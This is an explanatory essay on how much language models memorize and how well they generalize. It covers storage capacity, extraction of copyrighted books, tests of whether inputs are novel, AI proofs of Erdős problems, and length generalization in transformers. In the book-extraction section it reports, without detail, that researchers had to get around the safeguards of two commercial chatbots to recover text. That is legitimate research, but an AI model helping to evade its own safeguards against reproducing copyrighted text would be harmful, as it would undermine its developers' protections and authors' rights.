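A network's ability to use the facts it stores depends on how it stores them, not just on the number of bits. In most of Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, the biographies expressed each fact in many ways, and after some further training the networks could answer questions such as "What is Anya Forger's birthday?" When each person had a single biography with fixed wording, the networks stored almost as many bits. But Allen-Zhu and Li had found in earlier work that networks trained on data like this could answer hardly any of these questions.

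Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, argue that earlier studies underestimated capacity because they used too little training and too little tuning of settings. They looked for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could memorize a given number of random facts without error, training on each fact up to 40,000 times. For datasets of 45 to 49,920 facts, they found that the number of facts a network could memorize grew exponentially with its width, which is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token.

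Storing many more facts takes more than a slightly wider network. A transformer also has an embedding table, with one list of numbers for every token in its vocabulary, and in these experiments the vocabulary grew with the number of facts. Random facts can't take up less room than the information they contain, so the weights as a whole, including this table, have to grow too. The result is a reason to think 2 or 3.6 bits per weight is an underestimate, but the capacity can't exceed the 16 or 32 bits that each weight occupies.

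Basareh and colleagues also trained networks on facts with some structure. In one dataset, whenever A had a certain relation to B, B had the same relation to A. Networks of a given width could memorize more facts with this structure than facts without it, which suggests that they used the regularity to save space.

### Capacity and the size of the training text

Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, the model can hold 28.8 billion bits. Even if each token contained only one bit, the training text would contain about 520 times that much. Three bits per token is more realistic, since that is about the loss of good models on text they haven't memorized.

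| Bits stored per weight | Capacity of 8 billion weights | Size of the text at 1 bit per token | Size of the text at 3 bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 billion bits | 940 times the capacity | 2,800 times |
| 3.6 | 28.8 billion bits | 520 times | 1,560 times |
| 16 (everything in the file) | 128 billion bits | 117 times | 350 times |

The figure of 3.6 comes from networks at least 400 times smaller than this model, and the figure of 2 from networks at least 16 times smaller. The conclusion doesn't depend on either figure. As the last row shows, the model could store less than 1% of the text even if every bit of the file held training data.

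At 3.6 bits per weight, the model has one bit of storage for every 520 tokens, or roughly 385 words. If that storage were spread evenly over its training text, the model could record about one yes-or-no answer per page, far too little to recover any particular passage. Ted Chiang's comparison with a blurry JPEG is therefore wrong if it means that a model keeps a blurry copy of every page.

But at three bits per token, a book of 100,000 tokens takes up 300,000 bits, so the model's 28.8 billion bits could still hold 96,000 such books word for word if they held nothing else. We can infer from the size limit that the model has to leave out most of its training text, but not which parts it keeps.

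### Getting books back out

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers used for training. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They repeated this every ten characters through the whole book.

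A passage counted as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%. A model that gave each of the 50 tokens a probability of about 87% would only just reach this threshold. A passage at the threshold takes about 10 bits to encode, compared with 150 bits at three bits per token.

On average, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights had memorized only about 0.6% of the passages in Books3. But the passages it could reproduce covered about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and nearly all of *1984*, compared with less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel. When the researchers gave the model the opening words "Mr. and Mrs. D" and let it continue from its own output, it produced nearly all of *Harry Potter*, though they had to supply the chapter headings because it tended to stop at the end of each chapter. They scored the similarity between its text and the book at 0.992, where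 1 is a perfect match.

Cooper and colleagues tested Llama on novels published after its training to check that the models weren't just good at guessing. In one novel, no passage had a probability above 1 in 10^15, apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations. Even the most predictable of the rest, out of about 62,000 passages, therefore took about 50 bits to encode. The model could not have guessed the wording of *Harry Potter*, so it must have stored the book.

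Commercial chatbots have safeguards against reproducing their training data. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of them in August and September 2025. They recovered 95.8% of the first *Harry Potter* book almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. With Claude and GPT-4.1 they first had to get around the safeguards. The settings differed between the chatbots, so these figures can't be used to rank the models by how much they have memorized. Most of their experiments with other books recovered 10% or less.

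### Why some passages stay

Memorizing a passage saves bits every time the passage occurs. A network with limited capacity therefore minimizes its loss by memorizing the passages that recur, such as a licence notice that appears on a million web pages.

*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) tested how often two open models, Comma and OLMo 3, reproduced the next 50 tokens of a passage from their training data.

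| Copies of the passage in the training data | Comma | OLMo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| 2 to 9 | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| 10 or more | 48.5% | 2.8% |

Repetition made a large difference for Comma, though the 48.5% figure comes from only 26 passages. The difference was much smaller for OLMo 3, so repetition can't be the only cause.

Popular books tend to be memorized the most, probably because people quote them widely online. Cooper and colleagues found that the seven largest models in their 2025 study, which came from four companies, had memorized the same two parts of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*. Both parts contain famous lines that appear on many websites.

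Larger networks also need less repetition. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports that large transformers can memorize a random sequence after seeing it once, and that practice at memorizing random sequences makes new ones quicker to memorize.

But size alone doesn't determine what a model memorizes. Llama 3.1 could reproduce passages covering about 49% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, compared with 4% for a DeepSeek model and 6% for a Qwen model of similar size. At 3.6 bits per weight, the Llama model could have held all of Books3 four times over if it had stored nothing else. Its failure to memorize most of those books therefore reflects how it used its capacity, not a lack of space.

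### Whether models copy

Authors and publishers have sued several AI companies for training on their works, and the lawsuits have made these findings part of a dispute about what a model is. An expert for the plaintiffs in *Bartz v. Anthropic* compared training to lossy compression and argued that a model just repeats its training data. The journalist Alex Reisner concluded from research on extracting books that language models "don't 'learn'—they copy". The companies tend to say that their models contain only statistical correlations.

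In *The Fallacy of Compression*, the legal scholar Matthew Sag accepts that training is compression in the computer scientist's sense but thinks the word misleads everyone else. An MP3 encoder discards the same kinds of detail from every recording, and listeners can use the result in place of the original. A language model keeps some works almost word for word and very little of others, and nobody can predict exactly which. Sag therefore argues that finding one memorized book doesn't show that the model has memorized the rest.

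The figures support him on this point, because a model that can store less than 1% of its training text can't be a copy of all of it. But a network that can produce a 304-page novel from a few words must hold the information that distinguishes that novel from others, so the claim that a model contains only general correlations is false. Whether such weights are legally a copy of the novel is a separate question. According to Ahmed and colleagues, two US courts had ruled by January 2026 that training can be fair use, with limitations, and both noted that the plaintiffs hadn't shown the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books. A German court had ruled that memorized text inside a model can itself be an infringing copy, but that decision was under appeal.

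Researchers also disagree about when output is evidence of memorization. Morris and colleagues argue that producing a string doesn't prove that a model memorized it, since a suitable prompt can make a model output almost anything, and a model may also work out an answer it has never seen. They trained small networks on web text with duplicates removed. As the amount of text grew, the networks completed passages from it less often, until they completed them no more often than new passages.

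Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, reply that output can be good evidence of memorization if researchers compare it with output for similar text that the model can't have seen. They gave OLMo 2, an open model with 32 billion weights, the openings of Wikipedia passages from before and after its training data ended. It correctly produced the next ten tokens for 7.54% of the older passages and 1.84% of the newer ones, so about a quarter of the apparent memorization was probably good prediction. For the next 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

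These results are compatible with those of Morris and colleagues, whose networks were small and saw each passage only once per pass through the data. Such passages may leave no trace that this kind of test can detect, though a much-quoted novel does.

The comparison with new text also reveals memorization that nobody could extract in practice. By this test, Llama 3.1 had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but 100,000 attempts per passage would reliably recover only 12.3% of the book. A passage that barely passed the test had a probability of 1 in 10^21, which means it would take 70 bits to encode instead of the usual 150. The model had therefore stored a good deal of information about the passage, even though it would almost never generate it.

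Researchers can easily overstate memorization by counting short matches. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) criticizes a paper claiming that models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books after further training. The criticized paper counted any run of five words that appeared in both the book and the output. For a book divided into 300 excerpts, it used 30,000 outputs, which together were about a hundred times as long as the book. A phrase such as "two cups on the table" would count even if the model had never seen the book. The usual minimum length for a match is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Cooper accepts that the paper also found some real copies hundreds of words long.

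### What still fits

Limited capacity rules out a complete lookup table for some tasks but not others. The table below compares the number of bits a complete lookup table of sums would need with the 28.8 billion bits that 8 billion weights can hold at 3.6 bits each.

| Digits in each number | Bits in the full table | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 million | 0.04% |
| 4 | 1.5 billion | 5% |
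| 5 | 180 billion | 6 times too large |
| 6 | 21 trillion | 730 times too large |

Correct sums of four-digit numbers are therefore no evidence against a lookup table in a model of this size, if the model saw those sums in training. The measured capacity matters most for five-digit numbers. If a + b and b + a share an entry, their table shrinks to 90 billion bits, which would fit into the file's nominal 128 billion bits but not into the measured 28.8 billion.

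Benchmark questions take up very little space. Suppose a million questions have 100 tokens each and their worked answers have 200 each. At three bits per token, the model could store them all word for word in 900 million bits, or 3% of its capacity. If the questions are multiple-choice with four options, it could store a 40-bit code to recognize each question and two bits for the answer, using only 0.15% of its capacity. A high score on a benchmark, even one with a million questions, therefore can't rule out memorization unless we know that the questions were new to the model.

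Templates make the problem harder. Consider the question "A shop sells pens at 14 pence each. How much do 23 pens cost?" Replacing 14 and 23 with every possible pair of two-digit numbers gives 8,100 questions, so a million such templates would give 8.1 billion. Even at only 14 bits per answer, storing every answer separately would take 113 billion bits, four times the model's capacity. But a million templates of 100 tokens each take only 300 million bits, and a single table with all 8,100 products adds about 113,000. A model could therefore answer billions of new questions using about 1% of its capacity, without any procedure for multiplying numbers that aren't in its table.

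## Whether test inputs are new to the model

A model with 8 billion weights has room for the answers to a million benchmark questions, so a high score is evidence against memorization only if the questions were new to it. "New" can mean at least four things:

1. The exact string of tokens never occurred in the training text.
2. The parts are familiar, but the model has never seen them combined in this way.
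3. The training text contained no examples of this kind of task.
4. Nobody had solved the problem when training ended.

An input can be new in one sense but not another. Changing a comma in a famous speech produces a new string, but a model can still continue the speech from memory. Compressing images was a new kind of task for Chinchilla, though it may have achieved some of the compression just by predicting that earlier patterns would continue. An unsolved problem may need only a familiar method that nobody has thought to try.

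### Interpolation and extrapolation

People often say that neural networks can only interpolate, meaning that they do well inside the range of their training examples and badly outside it. If a network is trained on temperatures from 2 to 30 degrees, then 17 degrees is inside the range and 45 is outside. With several variables, the range is usually defined as the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the training examples. The hull of three points on a sheet of paper is the triangle between them. A network interpolates when its input is inside the hull and extrapolates when its input is outside.

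Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that with more than about 100 variables almost every new example falls outside the hull. They cite a 1988 theorem about points drawn evenly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost certainly lies outside the hull unless the number of training points exceeds

2^(d/2) / d.

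For d = 100 this is about 11 trillion points. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has d = 3,072 and would require about 10^459. So many points are needed because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball is close to its surface. In 100 dimensions, the outer tenth of the radius contains 99.997% of the volume.

Balestriero and colleagues also tested three standard image collections, because real images don't fill a ball evenly. The share of test images inside the hull fell exponentially as they considered more pixels. They then repeated the test using some of the 512 numbers that a trained image network computes for each picture. With ten numbers chosen at random, at least 90% of the test images in each collection lay inside the hull. With 30, the shares were 14%, 0% and 1%. Networks correctly classify many images outside the hull, so being outside it doesn't mean that a network will fail.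 *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted that generalizing in high dimensions requires extrapolation in this sense, even when the new examples come from the same source as the old ones.

The definition is even less useful for text, because the same input can count as interpolation or extrapolation depending on how we encode it. Suppose we write each digit of two ten-digit numbers as ten zeros and ones, with a single 1 marking which digit it is. The pair becomes a list of 200 zeros and ones. No weighted average of other such lists can equal it, because an average of zeros and ones is 0 or 1 only when all of them agree. Every unseen pair is therefore outside the hull. If we instead treat the two numbers as the coordinates of a point in a square, nearly every new point lies inside the hull of a million random ones. If we encode tokens in the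 first way, every unseen text lies outside the hull, including the famous speech with one comma changed.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, found that in the last hidden layer of typical networks, most test examples lie inside the convex hull of the training examples. He also found that accuracy was more strongly related to how close a test example was to the training examples than to whether it was inside the hull. *Over-parameterization* (2022) likewise describes the extrapolation that image classification needs as "significant yet limited".

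Distance is a better measure of novelty than the hull, but it also depends on the representation. If a network's last layer places a new picture of a cat near pictures of other cats, the earlier layers have already done most of the processing needed to group them. Someone who says that a network merely interpolates between neighbours still has to explain what makes two inputs neighbours, as with the fuzzy hash tables that Yetman discusses.

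### Searching the training text

If the training text is public, researchers can check directly whether a string occurs in it. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, built an index of the Pile, the 334-billion-token training text of the Pythia models. An n-gram is a run of n tokens, and the novelty of a text at length n is the share of its n-grams that never occur in the training text. In their example, which uses letters instead of tokens, the training text consists of "hello" and "world". One of the five letters in "lloyd" is then new (y), as are two of its four adjacent pairs (oy and yd) and two of its three adjacent triples (loy and oyd).

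Merrill and colleagues used Reddit posts and scientific papers from after the Pile's collection date as human writing for comparison. They avoided the part of the Pile set aside for testing because a quarter of its documents shared a run of at least 50 tokens with the training text, and 2.4% of the 1,000-token samples occurred there in full. Text set aside for testing can still appear in the training data if the web contains other copies. The table compares the Reddit posts and papers with text from the largest Pythia model.

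| Length of run | New in Pythia's text | New in people's text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 8% | 5% |
| 10 tokens | 93% | 98% |
| 100 tokens | 99% | 100% |

Pythia copied more long runs than people did, but most of the ten-token runs it wrote were new. Many of the copied runs were software licences and standard code. One 64-token run from a licence occurs about 45,000 times in the Pile. Merrill and colleagues report that an earlier study by McCoy and others found the opposite in small models trained on 40 GB of text, whose short runs were less novel than people's and whose long runs were more novel. The difference may be due to scale, since larger Pythia models also copied more. For each position in a text, Merrill and colleagues measured the longest run ending there that also occurs in the Pile. These runs averaged 4.2 tokens for the smallest model, 6.2 for the largest and 4.7 for people.

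These figures rule out Pythia writing by pasting together long passages, but they don't rule out every kind of lookup. A table that lists which tokens followed each run of four could produce text in which most runs of ten were new, although it would never produce a new run of five. The new two-token runs are better evidence against such a table, since it can't produce a pair it has never recorded. But Pythia picked each token at random according to its probabilities, so some of those pairs may be mistakes. When Merrill and colleagues made the model favour its most likely tokens, only about 70% of its runs of ten were new.

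A search for exact strings also misses paraphrases, so an answer with new wording can still restate something on a web page. And a model can learn a method from a page that doesn't contain the answer. For example, an explanation of how to carry digits helps with sums that require carrying, but a search for the digits of a particular sum wouldn't find that explanation.

### Counting combinations

We can sometimes show by counting that most combinations of familiar parts must be new to the model. Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal proposed an argument of this kind. It is the basis of Skill-Mix, a test in which a model is asked to write a short text on a given topic using several randomly chosen skills, such as metaphor or a particular form of argument.

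Suppose there are 100 skills and 100 topics, and each appears in 1% of passages, independently of the others. A training text of 15 trillion tokens contains 150 billion passages of 100 tokens.

| Skills to combine | Possible requests | Training passages that fit each request, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 million | 1,500 |
| 4 | 392 million | 15 |
| 5 | 7.5 billion | 0.15 |
| 6 | 119 billion | 0.0015 |

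When a request combines three skills, the model has probably seen many suitable passages. With five, about 86% of the possible requests match no training passage, so a model that meets most random requests must be combining skills in ways it has never seen. These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that skills occur independently. Some skills often occur together, and those combinations will be much more common in the training text than the table suggests.

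Success would show that the model reuses parts, but the parts might hardly interact. For example, a model could retrieve one stock sentence for each skill and put the sentences side by side. A test of structure should therefore require combinations in which one part changes how the model must handle another, as "twice" changes "jump" in "jump twice".

Inventing words also guarantees new combinations. In *How Abstract Is Linguistic Generalization in Large Language Models?*, Wilson, Petty and Frank (2023) taught two made-up nouns to three early language models, BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa. A THAX was something one sprays or loads, and a GORX was something one sprays or loads it onto. Each model saw 12 simple sentences, such as "I sprayed the THAX onto the door". The researchers froze all the weights except those representing the two new words, so the models had to rely on their earlier training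 for everything else.

Wilson and colleagues then tested 78 sentence structures with eight verbs, including passives and questions such as "Which THAX was the GORX sprayed with?" The models put the right noun in the right position 81% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. THAX was a new word, so the models could not have stored a sentence containing it. Wilson and colleagues attribute the success to the way the models arrange words by meaning, which lets a new word placed correctly in that arrangement behave like the words near it.

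The models did worse when the researchers invented a verb. From active sentences, the models learned what could be the new verb's subject and object, and they applied this correctly in questions that kept the nouns in the same order. They often failed in passives, which reverse the order. A person who learns that cooks "fep" onions knows at once that onions are fepped by cooks. The models seemed to have learned how the passive works for verbs they had seen in it, and to have relied on word order for the new verb. So they had reusable parts, but which parts they could reuse depended on what was new in the input.

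### Removing examples from the training text

Writing test inputs that are new to a model is hard when the model was trained on much of the web. Conklin (2025), in *Information Structure in Mappings*, observes that developers often respond to failures on unfamiliar inputs by adding training data until little is unfamiliar, which reduces how much the model has to generalize. Chang and Bergen (2023), in *Language Model Behavior*, warn that models may have learned many rules of grammar mainly from memorized examples. Researchers can test this by training a new model without those examples.

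Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) studied four patterns in English grammar in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument for Neural Language Models*. Linguists in Chomsky's tradition have argued that children hear too few examples of these patterns to learn them without innate help. The researchers trained models on 10 to 50 million words of speech and simple writing, about as much as a child hears by the age of five. They used two versions of this text, one with every sentence that directly illustrated one of the patterns removed, and one that kept such sentences at their natural rate, which is about 0.2% for one pattern and 0.07% for another.

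The test consists of pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and a model passes if it finds the grammatical one more probable:

- **Islands:** "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" against "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?"
- **Questions:** "Will the man who did read the book leave?" against "Did the man who read the table will leave?"
- **Binding:** "The boy said the girl likes herself" against the same sentence with "himself".
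- **Wanna:** "When do you wanna laugh?" against "Who do you wanna laugh?"

The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model got right after training on 50 million words. The 5-gram model predicts each word from counts of short word sequences, so it is close to a lookup table.

| | Transformer, examples kept | Transformer, examples removed | 5-gram model, examples removed |
|---|---|---|---|
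| Islands | 76.2 | 72.2 | 61.4 |
| Questions | 54.1 | 53.8 | 56.9 |
| Binding | 62.1 | 65.1 | 43.1 |
| Wanna | 75.2 | 84.9 | 74.6 |

Removing the examples made no consistent difference to the transformers, so they must have learned what they knew from other sentences. But an above-average score may mean little, as the 5-gram results in the last column show. The 5-gram model did slightly better than the transformer on questions, and on "wanna" it matched the transformer that had seen the examples. Both transformers clearly outperformed it only on islands and binding, so only those results are good evidence that they learned more than short word sequences.

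Yang and colleagues based their definition of direct evidence on earlier research on children, and they say they can't rule out that the sentences left after filtering provided important cues. Filtering can even help, because removing many ordinary questions makes those with "wanna" a larger share of the remaining text.

GPT-5.4, a much larger commercial model, scored over 90% on each of the test's nine subcategories. But nobody removed the examples from its training text, so its score doesn't show that it could succeed without them.

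### Altering known problems

Retraining a large commercial model on filtered text would be very expensive, so testers often change the questions instead. GSM-Symbolic, for example, turns school word problems into templates whose names and numbers can vary. If a model solves the original problem but fails when only the numbers change, it probably memorized the original or relied on an accidental detail.

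Success is harder to interpret because, as with the earlier question about the price of pens, a model could store a template and look up the product of any two numbers. To rule this out, testers have to change the calculation as well as the numbers. If someone takes 23 pens at 14 pence each and every fifth pen is free, she pays for 19 pens, which comes to 266 pence, but the stored template gives 322. A model that handles many such changes must be using the relation between the price, the number of pens and the offer, unless it also has a template for each kind of offer.

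### Problems that nobody had solved

Unsolved problems in mathematics are attractive as tests because a model can't have memorized a solution that didn't exist when its training ended. But people can easily be wrong about whether a problem is unsolved. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website of more than 1,200 problems posed by Paul Erdős. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Bloom replied that GPT-5 had found existing papers with solutions he hadn't known about.

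AI systems have since solved problems that really were open. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, and in August it announced that its Astra model had solved ten more problems in mathematics and computer science. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI announces its "next major model" Astra*, nobody had made progress on any of the ten for at least a decade.

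Tao (2026) complains in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that most evidence of this kind doesn't come from controlled tests. Companies announce successes but not failures, and they often don't disclose how many attempts they made, how much people helped or how much of the solution was already in the literature. In Astra's case, eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that OpenAI acknowledged failing on other major problems but didn't say how many.

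Two projects chose their problems in advance. First Proof, which Tao describes, collects problems that mathematicians have solved but never posted online. For seven of the ten problems in its second set, at least one of four AI systems produced an acceptable proof. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes the other project, a set of 68 conjectures that Bloom selected as especially interesting and difficult from the 652 problems on his site that were still open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs.

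Each of five models got one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, and the other four models resolved none. In further attempts, many with larger budgets, Astra resolved three more, at a total cost of over $220,000. The low score may understate the models' ability, since they had to find the argument and also write out every step in Lean. For comparison, the 18-page disproof of the unit distance conjecture became 1.2 million lines of Lean.

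One of the two, problem 126, concerns sums of pairs of numbers from a set. The set {1, 2, 4} gives the sums 3, 5 and 6, and three primes (2, 3 and 5) divide at least one of them. Erdős and Paul Turán proved in 1934 that for a set of n numbers, the number of such primes grows at least as fast as log n. Erdős later asked whether it must grow faster, and Astra proved that it grows at least as fast as √n. For a million numbers, this raises the lower bound from about 14 to 1,000, leaving aside constant factors.

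Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, compared Astra's repeated solutions to the same problems. Astra's four proofs for problem 126 seemed to use three different arguments, and its six disproofs of problem 74 also seemed to use three. This is further evidence against memorization, since a model that had stored one proof would be unlikely to find three.

The test won't stay new to models. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026. Many of these solutions came from a single OpenAI release that month, which contained 722 papers on 372 open problems, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). None of the models that Epoch AI had tested by then had training data recent enough to include the solutions, but later models may.

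### How near a new solution may lie

A new proof can differ only slightly from published work. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a range from reproducing a known solution to recombining known techniques in ways that count as real research. They say that many of the Erdős problems solved by AI were obscure, and that the solutions only slightly modified well-known techniques. In contrast, many mathematicians had worked on the unit distance conjecture.

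Even a famous problem may have a solution close to existing work. Astra also proved a conjecture that Erdős and Vera Sós made in 1962, about how many connections a network needs before it must contain every tree-shaped network of a given size. Bloom calls the proof "surprisingly short and elegant". It counts the same collection of orderings in two ways, which is a standard method in this field, but nobody had found the right collection to count. Bloom says it will take time to work out how another of Astra's proofs, which he considers the hardest of the five, relates to earlier research.

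In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the length, in bits, of the shortest hint that would let experts reconstruct it. We could apply the same measure to a model. If the model finds a proof without help, it can reach that proof from what it already has, even if the proof surprises people.

*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports that a system built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, working without internet access, arrived at the central approach of OpenAI's solution to the unit distance problem after 15 rounds of exploration. The system's developers already knew that the problem had a solution, which is itself a hint. But picking one of Bloom's 652 open problems takes fewer than ten bits, and saying that the conjecture is false takes one more. If a hint that small is enough, several models could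 probably have found the idea.

The evidence about Astra's ten results is weaker. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi repeats a claim that two earlier models have since proved one of them. OpenAI had already published its own proof by then, so those models may have had access to it.

Even if a solution is close to earlier work, finding it takes more than retrieval. If a proof had 1,000 steps with only two options at each, there would be about 10^301 candidates, far too many to try blindly in the 16 hours that Astra spent on problem 126. Astra must have some way of favouring promising steps and reuse it across problems. But we can't attribute all of the success to the weights. In Epoch AI's tests, the model could consult 476,000 mathematics papers, save notes, run calculations and use Lean to reject faulty proofs. The argument from size compares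 the size of a lookup table with the network's storage, and here much of the storage was outside the network.

*From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a stricter test proposed by the mathematician Peter Sarnak, who calls it the AlphaZero Test. A theorem prover would have to prove or disprove the Ramanujan conjecture from its elementary statement, without outside data or theory. Mathematicians have proved the conjecture, but only with theory developed long after Ramanujan stated it. Current language models couldn't take the test, because their training data includes that theory. Someone would have to train a system without it, as Yang and colleagues did for grammar.

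## Tests on longer and deeper inputs than those in training

Researchers who train their own network can also ensure that test inputs are new by limiting the length of its training examples. If a network has seen only sums of numbers with up to ten digits, every sum of two twenty-digit numbers is new to it. A table of the shorter sums would not contain the answer, but the addition method taught in school would still work because it repeats the same step for each column. Length generalization means performing correctly on inputs longer than any in training. A related test increases depth, the number of steps that depend on one another. For example, finding c from "a = 3, b = a, c = b" requires following a chain of assignments, and researchers can make the chain as long as they like.

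Tests on longer inputs can distinguish procedures that are equally compact. Levesque's Book B and the method that uses remainders can both add twenty ten-digit numbers, but the remainders determine a total only if it is below about 200 billion. Fifty random ten-digit numbers add up to about 250 billion on average, so the remainder method would get nearly all such lists wrong, while a reader of Book B could add them using the same instructions. The remainder method isn't a lookup table, so a failure on longer inputs doesn't show that a system is one.

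Some heuristics also remain accurate on moderately longer inputs. For example, the network that ignores carries from more than three columns away gets about 0.3% of ten-digit sums wrong. If it treats every column alike, it will get about 0.8% of twenty-digit sums wrong, 4% of 100-digit sums and 36% of 1,000-digit sums. A test at twice the training length would therefore hardly reveal that the network ignores those carries.

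### Early failures

SCAN, the set of navigation instructions with the "jump" test, also included a length test, in which Lake and Baroni trained networks on instructions that call for short action sequences and tested them on ones that call for longer sequences. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), the networks did very poorly on this test too. Lake and Baroni's *Generalization without systematicity* (2017) contrasts this with a person who learns the new adjective "daxy" and can immediately use it in endlessly many sentences.

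*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) replied that SCAN doesn't necessarily test for strong generalization. If it doesn't, even a good score would be weak evidence of systematic rules. A convolutional network later did better on SCAN, but its mistakes were unsystematic, which suggested that it hadn't fully learned any of the rules.

*Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (2022) tested four LaMDA models that had already learned from ordinary text and had 244 million to 64 billion weights. The researchers trained them further on parity, the task of saying whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even or odd number of ones, using strings of 10 to 21 bits. The models became nearly perfect within that range but got worse on longer strings, and model size made little difference. The result was the same for a task using chains of variable assignments.

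There are about 4.2 million strings of 10 to 21 bits, and each has a one-bit answer. At 3.6 bits per weight, even the smallest model could store all of these answers, so near-perfect scores within the training range don't rule out a lookup table. The models also had more than enough room for the general parity procedure, which only keeps one bit of memory and flips it at every 1, but training didn't produce it.

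In 2023 Nouha Dziri and colleagues tested language models on multiplication and on a puzzle that involves choosing numbers from a list so that their total is as large as possible and no two are neighbours. *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) describes Dziri's team as suggesting that transformers lack the power to compute functions composed of many simpler steps.

### What changes with length inside a transformer

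A transformer processes many tokens at once, so it needs some way to represent their order. One common method adds a separate list of numbers, called a position encoding, for each position in the text. If no training example is longer than 40 tokens, training never adjusts the list for position 41, and the network never learns to use it. Some designs leave out position encodings but can still get some information about order, because each token can draw only on those before it.

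Attention, by which a token collects information from other tokens, can also cause failures on longer inputs. It takes a weighted average in which the weights add up to 1. Suppose a network gives the relevant token 1,000 times as much weight as each irrelevant one. The relevant token then gets 98% of the total weight in a context of 20 tokens, 83% in one of 200 and only 33% in one of 2,000. Training on short inputs may never have required the network to concentrate its attention more sharply than that.

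A transformer also has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can compute one after another before it produces a token. It can't complete an arbitrarily long chain of steps within that limit unless it can do many of them in parallel. If it writes out intermediate results, it runs through all its layers again for each token, so longer problems get more computation. Raju and Netrapalli use this point against the suggestion from Dziri's team. Transformers that write intermediate steps can provably compute more than those that answer immediately.

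### Which tasks should extend

RASP is a programming language whose operations resemble those a transformer can perform. In 2024 Hattie Zhou and colleagues conjectured that transformers tend to generalize to longer inputs on tasks that a short program in RASP-L, a restricted version of the language, can solve at every length. This RASP-L conjecture implies a preference for short descriptions, but only in a language whose operations resemble the network's.

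A related language, C-RASP, has a more exact theory. Its programs count the earlier positions that meet some condition, then add or compare the counts. To recognize the strings in the earlier example, a's followed by equally many b's, a program can count the a's, the b's, and the a's that have a b somewhere before them. It accepts the string if the first two counts are equal and the third is zero. The same program works for strings of any length. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proves that, under an idealized model of training, transformers generalize to longer inputs on every task that has a C-RASP program.

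Parity has no such program, because comparing counts doesn't reveal whether a count is even. Changing any one bit reverses the right answer, but in a 500-bit string it changes the average of the bits by only 1/500, which is a small signal for an operation that takes averages.

The order of difficulty is reversed for a machine that reads one letter at a time. It needs only two states for parity, but no fixed number of states is enough for equal runs of a's and b's. Whether a procedure is simple depends on the machine that runs it, so a very short solution in ordinary terms is a poor guide to what a transformer will learn.

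The theory has predicted results well in small experiments. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) trained transformers on strings of up to 200 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed high on tasks with C-RASP programs and fell steadily with length on tasks without them, regardless of the random initial weights. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) reports that earlier experiments followed the same pattern. Networks without position encodings tended to succeed on tasks expressible in plain C-RASP, and networks with a separate encoding for each position tended to succeed on tasks expressible in a version of C-RASP that can refer to positions.

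The theory also makes predictions about looking things up in context, which language models often have to do. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) derives a guarantee for retrieving the neighbour of an item that occurs only once in the context. When the item occurs several times, the guarantee holds for only some versions of the task.

The idealized model considers a series of transformers trained on longer and longer inputs. The theorem implies that they eventually settle on one algorithm, but a developer can't use it to determine whether training on 200 symbols is enough. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) reports a proof that no algorithm can compute the required training length for C-RASP tasks in general, and improves the known bounds for two simpler classes of task. It also measures length after compressing repetitions, so that a run of 1,000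 a's counts as only slightly longer than the numeral 1,000, and proves that the training length then needs to grow only polynomially.

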